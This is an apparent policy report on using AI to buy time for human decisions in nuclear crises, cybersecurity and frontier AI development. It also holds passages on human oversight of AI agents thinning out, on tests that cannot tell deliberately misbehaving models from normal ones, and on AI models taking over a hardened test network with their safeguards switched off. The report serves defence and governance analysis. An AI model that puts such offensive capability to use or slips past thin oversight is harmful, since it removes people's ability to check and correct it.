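# Using AI to buy time for human decisions instead of acting at machine speed

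## What a decision window is and how it could be lengthened

A decision window is the time people have to decide how to respond to a threat. It equals the time until the harm becomes irreversible, minus the time needed to detect the threat, confirm that it is real and carry out a response. Nuclear planners have worried about such windows since the early missile age, because a president who learns of an attack may have only minutes to respond. Security engineers make a similar calculation when they compare how long a vault door will hold with how soon the police can arrive.

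Artificial intelligence can shorten the decision window by letting one party to a contest act at machine speed, too fast for people to judge each step. The obvious response is for the other side to hand its decisions to AI too. Another is to use AI to give people more time, by making systems harder to break, building reserves, watching rivals more closely or slowing a crisis once it starts. The rival AI may serve a competing state or company, or it may pursue aims of its own. Writers on military crises mostly have the first case in mind, while writers on AI companies worry about both.

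### The delegation trap

The delegation trap begins when one side adopts AI and acts faster. Its rival must respond faster or lose, so it adopts AI too. Once machines do most of the work on both sides, the slowest part of each process is the person who reviews and approves decisions, and each side can gain more by removing that person than by improving its machines. People may keep a formal veto for a long time, but they rely on AI advisers to keep up with the rival's AI, and eventually they lack the practice or the knowledge of events to decide without those advisers.

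The pressure to skip human review grows as automation proceeds. Suppose a research cycle takes nine days of experiments and one day of human review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time, which few managers would think worth the risk. If AI runs the experiments ten times faster, the cycle takes 1.9 days, the review takes up more than half of it, and skipping it would more than double the pace. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's Law.

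*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the firms that build the most capable AI. One of them, Anthropic, reports that its Claude model spends around 80% of its time in work sessions waiting for human input. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering there at any one time. AI "led" 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Companies disclose such figures voluntarily and choose their own measures, so comparisons between them are unreliable, but the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic is clear.

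Armies face similar pressure. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, quote former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, who expected algorithms to push fighting to "machine speed", and Chinese scholars who foresee a "battlefield singularity" in which events outrun human decisions. Leaders who fear losing before they can see the loss coming may escalate early. They have lost what the paper calls "the security of time". Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries least sure that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike to take the biggest risks with automation.

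*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes much the same prediction about weaker states that are losing ground, and warns that a race could end with AI deciding on nuclear launches. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", also called Perimeter, as a precedent. According to accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collected, the system used light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would check for communications to the General Staff and wait fifteen minutes to an hour for an order to halt.

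Neither side has to want a fast war to feel pressure to act quickly. Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a false alarm can start a nuclear war only if it leads someone to decide to attack, and that it leads to that decision only if striking first brings an enormous advantage. Each side then has a reason to hurry, and knowing that the other has the same reason gives it a second one. If neither side lost anything by waiting an hour, both could wait for better evidence.

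The last step of the trap, where people lose the ability to decide, is harder to document than the first ones. In one case, at the start of the Iraq war in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People held the final authority to fire both times, but Army investigators found automation bias, the habit of surrendering judgement to a machine, throughout the Patriot community. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that fits such cases. People are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They can therefore lose control just by having too little time to react, even if no AI gains it.

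So far, nobody has given up human control entirely. The United States, France, Britain and China have each promised to keep people in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Pistillo and colleagues find that people at AI companies still set the higher-level directions and make the most important decisions about whether to proceed, although the companies expect AI to be developing its own successors, with no human in the loop, in 2027 or 2028.

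*Triple Risk* acknowledges that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational, and it isn't hard to improve on the decisions of a tired official with eight minutes to think. But the case for delegation depends on whether the AI's goals match its owners' goals, and the evidence on that is poor. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A government that delegates for lack of time would also have no time to check the AI.

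### Who has proposed buying time

Schelling's own remedy was to build forces that did not have to be launched at once. Radar and satellites might give a president fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, but then he must either launch on a possible false alarm or risk losing the missiles. Submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos remove much of that pressure because they can survive a first strike. Schelling saw "double security" in this, since an opponent who knows that the other side can wait has less reason to fear a hasty strike and can wait too.

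According to a Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive, a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Congress later asked for a study of ways to give the president more time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out at the Institute for Defense Analyses (*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*). A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), called "decide under attack", would let the president order a delayed response. It would replace the current practice of preparing to fire before the enemy's missiles land, known as launch under attack or launch on warning.

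AI was brought into the debate as a way to make better use of the same minutes. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that automated processing of sensor data could help countries "buy time", because leaders who can see what an adversary's forces are doing need not assume the worst. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, similarly argued that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

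The official transcript does not contain that phrase. In the *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) talks of "enabling faster and better decisions" and insists on keeping a human decision in the loop. His successor, Admiral Correll, has spoken of "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*.

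The same software can give leaders more time to decide or let them act faster. If AI cuts four minutes from the time it takes to confirm a warning, a government can give those minutes to the president, or it can plan to fire four minutes sooner, which leaves its opponent four minutes fewer. Horowitz and colleagues concede in a footnote that automation giving one side more time may do harm once both sides use it to react at machine speed. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) argues that AI should "create more time for accurate and informed decisions, not rush them". Higgins also calls for crisis communication channels between the nuclear powers and doubts whether AI can be trusted in early warning at all.

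The other group asking for time works on AI itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that automated AI research may push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but do not ask for a slowdown now. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them.

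Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) comes closest to a general programme for using AI to buy time for human decisions. It proposes speeding up particular applications, including forecasting, automated negotiation, treaty verification and information security, some of which could help rivals agree to slow down. It acknowledges that the head start might be only weeks or months for the most commercially attractive tools. Even that could matter if a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. The paper also notes that one organisation can often build a useful tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require everyone's consent.

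### The arithmetic of a window

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, supplied the formula that turns these proposals into something one can add up. He set it out in a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then in a book, *Time Based Security*, which Interpact Press published in 1999 and on which he based the later article *It's About Time* (2001). A system is secure if

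P > D + R

where P is protection time (how long the defences hold), D is detection time and R is reaction time.

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop. The window glass gives no protection, so the protection time, P, is zero. An alarm detects the break-in within a second. Dialling the police, checking that the call looks genuine and dispatching a car then take 20 seconds each. The car needs at least another minute to arrive, so the thieves have 121 seconds or more. Schwartau calls this the exposure, E, which is the detection time plus the reaction time (E = D + R), and suggests assuming that P is zero for computer networks too, since no one can say how long their defences will hold. If a network detects an intruder in 10 seconds and needs nine minutes to alert someone, get that person to a keyboard and fix the problem, its exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

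A defender can detect an attack quickly and still fail to respond in time. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which turns Schwartau's idea into a mathematical game between attacker and defender, opens with an example. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot told ground control that he had hijacked his own plane and was flying it to Geneva, so detection was almost immediate. But the Swiss Air Force sent no escort, because the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. and the air force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

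Schwartau's inequality tells a defender whether a response can arrive in time. It leaves out how long anyone has to think about which response to make. For that, the formula needs two changes:

W = T − D − V − R

W is the decision window. T is the time from the start of the attack to irreversible harm. It replaces P because a broken defence is not always a disaster. V is the time needed to verify a warning. Schwartau counts the police's check of the call as part of reaction, but *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, treats verification separately. It requires barriers to delay an intruder long enough for both "threat assessment" and the arrival of guards. The extended formula is this report's own illustration.

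If W is negative, people cannot decide in time and must act before they have checked, let a machine act, or accept the harm.

| Method | Term it moves | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | T rises | Changes to a system make attacks fail or take longer |
| Buffers | T rises | Spare capacity absorbs the first blow, so the response can come later |
| Holding actions | T rises | An automatic, reversible step limits damage until people decide |
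| Watching rivals | D falls, and sometimes V | Signs of an attack arrive sooner, or from more than one source |
| Crisis communication | V falls; T may rise | A rival can explain an incident or agree to a pause |
| Faster execution | R falls | Orders and repairs take less time |
| Pacing | T rises | Dangerous capabilities arrive later |

Most of the methods sensibly aim to increase T. Once an attack has begun, D, V and R cannot fall below zero, so reducing them can add at most D + V + R to the window, while the gain from increasing T has no such limit. The only way to exceed that limit without increasing T is to get warning before the attack starts, which in effect makes D negative.

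### A missile warning in numbers

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If the American president wants the option of launching land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, T is 30 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radar take 3 minutes to detect the launch (D), officers take 10 minutes to rule out a false alarm and brief the president (V), and transmitting the order and launching the missiles takes 9 minutes (R).

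W = 30 − 3 − 10 − 9 = 8 minutes

Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives two to three minutes at best, some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten, and an issue brief, also from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says at most twelve. Part of the variation probably comes from different estimates of R, the time needed to carry out a launch. The issue brief allows two minutes to launch a land-based missile and twelve to launch one from a submarine. An article in War on the Rocks puts the launch sequence at five minutes or more, and in a 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive, Minuteman missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Because the decision window is so short, a difference of a few minutes in R can double it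 or nearly eliminate it.

The president's time to decide is whatever remains after verification and the other steps, so a small saving in those steps can lengthen it considerably. If AI cut verification from 10 minutes to 6, the president would have 12 minutes instead of 8, which is half as much again. Adding a second round of checks lasting 8 minutes would instead leave no time to decide. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to verify a satellite warning, issued with the highest confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and, relying on what he later called a funny feeling in his gut, correctly reported a malfunction.

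If enough weapons and commanders would survive an attack for the president to delay the response, the deadline, T, is no longer the moment of impact. With T at 24 hours and the other terms unchanged, W is 23 hours and 38 minutes. Perfect sensors, by comparison, would add at most 13 minutes. But the other terms might not stay the same. The United States built its ability to launch under attack because it feared losing its command system, and even the president, in the first strike. If communications were lost, R might stretch to days, or no one might be left to give the order. A longer T therefore helps only if the people and communication links needed to order a response also survive.

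T must also end at the right event. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a reported speed of 70 knots, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Russia cannot recall the weapon, its own last chance to decide passes at launch, and any negotiations during those 41 hours would take place with a nuclear strike already on its way.

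### When the rival gets faster

No amount of computing shortens the flight of a ballistic missile. A good deal of what else goes into T is work, though, such as finding a weakness, writing an exploit or planning an operation, and AI can do work faster. To separate the two, split T into a part F that physics or institutions fix and a part M that shrinks as the rival's speed s increases:

T = F + M/s

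so that

W = F + M/s − D − V − R

Today's speed is s = 1, and a rival that works ten times as fast has s = 10. As s grows, M/s approaches zero and W approaches F − D − V − R. Both the split and the formula it builds on are this report's own illustrations.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker needs 60 hours to get into a bank's network and set up a fraudulent transfer (M = 60). The bank holds every large transfer for 12 hours before releasing it (F = 12) and can't recover the money after that. It needs 4 hours to detect the intrusion, 3 to confirm it and 3 to block the payment. The table compares this bank with one that holds transfers for only 6 hours.

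| Rival's speed (s) | Window with a 12-hour hold | Window with a 6-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 hours | 56 hours |
| 2 | 32 hours | 26 hours |
| 5 | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 100 | 2.6 hours | −3.4 hours |
| Without limit | 2 hours | −4 hours |

Against today's attacker, the two banks have similar decision windows of 62 and 56 hours. Against a very fast attacker, only the first bank still has time to make a decision, because the second bank's window closes at s = 15.

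Better defences that add 30 hours to the attacker's work give the bank 30 more hours now, but only 3 hours against an attacker ten times as fast and 18 minutes against one a hundred times as fast. Adding 3 hours to the hold gives the bank 3 more hours whatever the attacker's speed. So a measure that adds a lot of time in today's tests may add very little later, and an administrative delay may stay useful for longer. If the bank uses AI to halve its own 10 hours of detecting, checking and blocking, the limits in the last row rise to 7 hours and 1 hour, and the second bank again has time for a decision.

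In the limit, the window stays open only if F > D + V + R. This is Schwartau's inequality again, with the fixed delay F in place of the strength of the defences. How fixed F is depends on the case, since a rival could avoid a hold by persuading a clerk to waive it.

### Minutes, weeks and years

Decision windows occur on at least three timescales, and the terms behave differently on each. In missile warning, the window lasts minutes. Almost all of T is flight time, which is fixed, so a faster rival AI mostly affects what happens before launch and how quickly each side feels it must respond. Some nuclear crises last longer. The Congressional Research Service notes that even during the Cold War, a massive surprise attack was only one of the ways a nuclear war might have begun.

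Cyberattacks usually run from hours to weeks, and there the weak term has been detection. Farhang and Grossklags went through a public database of security incidents up to 2016 and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days. Only five cases had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to get data out, and four of those also gave a definite discovery time:

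| Incident | Data gone after | Victim noticed after |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In all four cases, the window closed before anyone knew it had opened, so W was negative even with V and R at zero. Four cases prove little about cyberattacks in general, and these predate the use of AI agents by attackers or defenders. But giving executives more time to deliberate would not have helped these victims, who needed to notice the attacks sooner.

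AI development itself takes place over months to years. If the harm to avoid is a company unknowingly handing its research to a misaligned system, the companies' own forecasts put T at roughly one to two years from late 2026. Much of that is M, because the remaining work is AI research and AI is doing more and more of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite projections that fully automated research would compress several years of progress into one.

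The other terms are long, and no one has measured them. D is large because governments learn what happens inside the companies from voluntary and irregular disclosures. V is a bigger problem because tests cannot reliably tell a misaligned model from an aligned one. *Pacing the Frontier* says the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier as a whole do not yet exist, so R would include the time a government needs to build them. The signatories are in effect asking for work on R to start early. Pistillo and colleagues would start with D, and propose a minimum standard for what companies must report about the work, review and decisions they hand to AI.

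## Hardening systems so that attacks take longer

Hardening computer systems consists largely of repairing software flaws before an attacker uses them. Somebody has to find the flaw, write a fix (a patch), test that the patch works without breaking anything else, and install it on every machine that runs the software. AI has made finding flaws much faster and can write many of the patches, but checking, testing and installing still depend mostly on people, old equipment and maintenance schedules.

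### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Much of the recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes similar gains in the software inside connected devices.

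Someone then has to check each finding. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Results can be much worse for individual projects. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanner, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck.

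How long a patch takes depends heavily on who writes it. Companies repairing their own code with a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In open-source projects, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks each to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Volunteer maintainers also need rest. The OpenJS Foundation, which processes flaw reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, and no emergency came up during the break. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the foundation still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far.

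Public record-keeping has fallen behind too. Defenders use the US National Vulnerability Database to judge which flaws matter to them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the database's staff have since April 2026 prioritized flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. They still list every other flaw, but have not scheduled the analysis that would make those entries useful.

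Testing and installing patches is hard to automate because a bad patch may cut off a company's whole network. Attackers face less risk, since they can try again if a program fails. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Automated tools also suit attackers because they get a clear signal when an attack succeeds, while defenders often can't tell whether a change has worked. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. For lower-risk actions, the NCSC offers a framework for judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

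Old equipment slows patching further. A factory controller or hospital scanner may run for decades, and its owner may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update it. Sometimes the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches or gone out of business, so the owner can only isolate or replace the machine. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses, and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

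### How fast attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them

Google's security researchers measure how long after a patch is released attackers first exploit the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) to minus seven days in 2025 (Google Cloud, *M-Trends 2026*), so exploitation now begins, on average, a week before the patch is released.

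VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited flaws. The best recent figures on repairs come from the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2026 report covered more than 13,000 organisations and was summarised by CyberScoop.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
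| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by publication day | 28.93% (2025) | 23.43% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to repair a flaw fully | 32 days (previous report) | 43 days (2026 report) |
| Share of critical, known exploited flaws that organisations fully repaired | 38% (previous report) | 26% (2026 report) |

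Google's figure of minus seven days and VulnCheck's figure of 80 days are compatible. Google's is a mean, so a few flaws that spies exploited in secret for months can lower it a lot. VulnCheck's is a median, and it includes the time before anyone notices the exploitation. Both cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers have exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws so far.

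Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so AI models from 2026 did not cause the slower repairs in the table. Organisations were already patching more slowly before the surge in flaws found by AI, and the number of critical flaws they had to patch had risen by about half.

Installing patches faster would help a great deal. A US government directive, BOD 26-04, now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. An organisation that did this, instead of taking the median 43 days, would give attackers 40 fewer days to exploit a published flaw. Organisations attacked before a patch exists need some other protection, such as taking the vulnerable machine off the internet.

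### The head start from early access

Project Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders who get a strong model first can repair their software before attackers get a similar one. In June 2026, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). The defenders' head start is temporary because other companies will build comparable models. Defenders also need part of that time for repairs, since finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is in place.

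A typical repair takes about eight weeks, with two weeks to write the patch and 43 days to install it, not counting the time needed to find, check and report the flaw. If attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do, there is enough time to repair only the flaws reported in roughly the first four months. With a two-month head start, there is enough time to repair almost none. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable model helps them exploit it faster on machines that haven't been updated.

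The head start has led to few fixes so far. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were recent and the usual disclosure rules allow 90 days for a repair. On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings of all severities and only 217 fixes, by VulnCheck's count. Over the previous eight weeks, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

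Those numbers make the programme look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, which outsiders can't count. The partners with paid security teams have probably gained much more time than the volunteers.

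The ledger also suggests that an unrepaired flaw does not stay secret for long. Between September and November, the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. In these cases another defender apparently did so, but attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws.

By mid-November, about seven months after Glasswing began, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated its cyber capability "Critical". OpenAI's safeguards are now the main obstacle to using that model to attack unrepaired software. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers so far seem to be doing well enough with old flaws, so many organisations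 could gain more time by installing the patches they already have than by finding new flaws.

### Replacing the world's cryptography

Some repairs take decades. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key or check a digital signature, and much of it relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements, known as "post-quantum" cryptography, in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In March 2025 the NCSC advised organisations to find their vulnerable systems and plan the change by 2028, make the most urgent changes by 2031 and finish by 2035.

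Installation takes most of that time. Large organisations rarely have a list of every place where they use cryptography. Some of it is built into chips in payment cards, electricity meters and satellites, where a software update may not reach it. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method before either can drop the old one.

A weakness can become known much faster. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium published an attack on SIKE, an encryption method that NIST was still considering after nearly five years of public scrutiny. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Hardly anyone depended on SIKE yet, so abandoning it was easy. If AI can do such mathematics in days, the next weakness could be in a method that billions of devices already use.

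The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether a replacement will come in time. Data are at risk if

X + Y > Z

where X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long the replacement takes and Z is the time until someone can break the old method. X belongs in the sum because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its cryptography and has 15 years before a quantum computer can break its current cryptography. The last records it sends under the old system need protection until year 18, so they become readable three years too early. If AI-assisted research brings the quantum attack forward to year 10, the hospital would need to have finished the replacement already. AI can help the hospital search its software for old cryptography, but it can't do much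 to speed up replacing scanners and door locks.

### Proving that software has no flaws of a given kind

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and nobody knows how many remain. Formal verification tries to rule out whole classes of flaws in advance. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do. They then prove that the program meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

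The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and processor. A team in Australia completed the main proof in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 11 person-years, not counting work on the tools. At that rate, a browser with 20 million lines would take about 25,000 person-years, and the true figure could be higher because the parts of a large program interact.

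AI could make such proofs take much less work to produce. Proof-writing is unusually safe to delegate to AI because the checker rejects any step that does not follow, so people need not trust the AI or even understand its proof. People still have to decide what the specification should say.

A proof can also keep its value as rival AI gets faster, unlike defences that only add work for the attacker. If a proof rules out a flaw and its assumptions hold, even the fastest attacker cannot find that flaw. In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA gave professional hackers access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system. Engineers had rebuilt the system using verified software, and after six weeks the hackers had not reached the flight controls.

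A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, and only if the proof's assumptions hold. If a banking program's specification requires only that transfers never change the total amount of money in all accounts, a program that moves every customer's savings into a thief's account satisfies it. Proofs also usually assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and those that do offer no protection against flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre. Researchers revealed these two flaws in 2018, and they let programs on many common processors read data they should not have been able to reach.

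Bugs are also common where verified code meets unverified code. In 2017, a team at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. All 16 were in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code around the verified parts. Verifying software also doesn't prevent a caller from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

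### A hardened network with nobody defending it

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its most demanding test yet of how long well-hardened systems can withstand attacks by AI. Its earlier test network, The Last Ones, was weakly defended and had a planted way in. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

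The new network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems without instructions on how to do it.

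*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

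The test differed from a real attack in several ways, most of them listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Some made the models' task easier than it would be in practice, and others made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely difference in a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Harder for anyone using the public versions |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents | Harder where defenders are watching |
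| A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Slower, because an attacker would first have to break in from outside |
| One Windows security feature was off and the patches dated from before September 2026 | Harder on an up-to-date network |
| The network was small, with no real users or leftover old systems | Easier in many real organisations |
| No person helped the models | Easier with human guidance, better tools or a larger budget |

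Hardening kept GPT-5.6 Sol out altogether, but it quickly became less effective as the models improved. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the median time that the same defences held fell by almost two thirds. The window formula predicts this when most of the time before irreversible harm is spent on work that a faster attacker can speed up.

The 15.4 hours help only if a defender notices the attack. If the attack began at 6 p.m., when the staff went home, the fastest run would finish at 11:18 that night and the median run at 9:24 the next morning. A company that checks its alarms only during office hours could lose control of its research systems before anyone had made a decision. With a good alarm and someone on call, the same company might have most of a night to investigate and respond. AISI did not test how soon defenders would have spotted the models, so the time they would have had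 to respond is unknown.

The low price also helps defenders. If a thorough attack on a small network costs $168 in model usage, a company could run one against a copy of its own systems after every major change and fix whatever the model finds. After the test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Neither measure deals with an intruder who is already inside the network. If that happens at night, the quickest safe response may be for a machine to disconnect the affected computers until someone can look at them.

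## Reserves and automatic holding actions

Disconnecting a suspect computer overnight is an easy choice if the company can do without it until morning. But if the computer runs a hospital ward, someone has to find out at once whether the alarm is real. A buffer, such as a spare machine or a paper system that staff have practised using, removes that pressure. Buffers and holding actions therefore work best together, because the holding action stops the damage from growing while the buffer helps people cope with the interruption.

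### Nuclear forces that can wait

A country can do without launch on warning if enough of its weapons, leaders and communications would survive a first strike. American officials believe theirs would. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide, notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. A president may instead "ride out" a strike, absorbing it and responding afterwards.

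In practice a president might still feel unable to wait. James Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the US-Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks. After observing many exercises, he expects that in the few minutes available a president would probably be unsure whether an attack was real. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) describes how this could end in disaster if the president fails to respond to a real attack, or answers a false warning with missiles that nobody can recall. He thinks both are more likely when the only choices seem to be launching at once and doing nothing.

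Under his alternative, "decide under attack", the president orders submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles to strike a few hours later. If no warheads arrive, the president cancels the order. If they arrive and kill the president, the crews carry it out at the set time. A president who survives can change the order to suit what has happened.

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Prove It Before You Use It* that the present policy leaves at most 25 minutes to detect the missiles, assess the warning, reach the president and decide. If the order were carried out only after a delay, the president could still cancel or revise it. The delay would add little time for the initial decision, because a president who may be about to die has to give the order before the warheads land. Within about half an hour, the warheads would have either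 landed or failed to appear, showing whether the warning was true. A three-hour delay would then leave the president roughly two and a half hours to change the order. A one-hour delay would be enough to expose most false alarms, and the extra hours would help mainly with working out who attacked and how to respond.

| Policy | What the president must do before impact | If the warning is false | If the attack kills the president |
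|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Decide whether to fire at once | Nobody can recall missiles already fired | Missiles already fired still strike; otherwise a successor must give the order |
| Decide under attack | Decide whether to give a delayed order | The president cancels the order | Crews carry out the delayed order |
| Riding out the attack | Nothing | There is no order to cancel | A successor must give the order |

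One objection to waiting is that the country would have to absorb a strike first, and Dumbacher points out that any nuclear detonation on American soil would be catastrophic. Firing sooner would not prevent one, though, because retaliating missiles do not stop those already in flight. At most, retaliation could destroy weapons the enemy had kept back for a second wave.

The disagreement about deterrence is harder to resolve because both sides are predicting what an enemy would believe, and there is little evidence to test their predictions. Dumbacher thinks that problems with deterrence and reassuring allies make the military unlikely to adopt the delayed order. Falcone and colleagues expect it to deter some attacks better than the present policy. An enemy might combine a real strike with cyberattacks that cast doubt on the warning, hoping to paralyse the president. This tactic would be less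 effective if the president could order a response without being certain.

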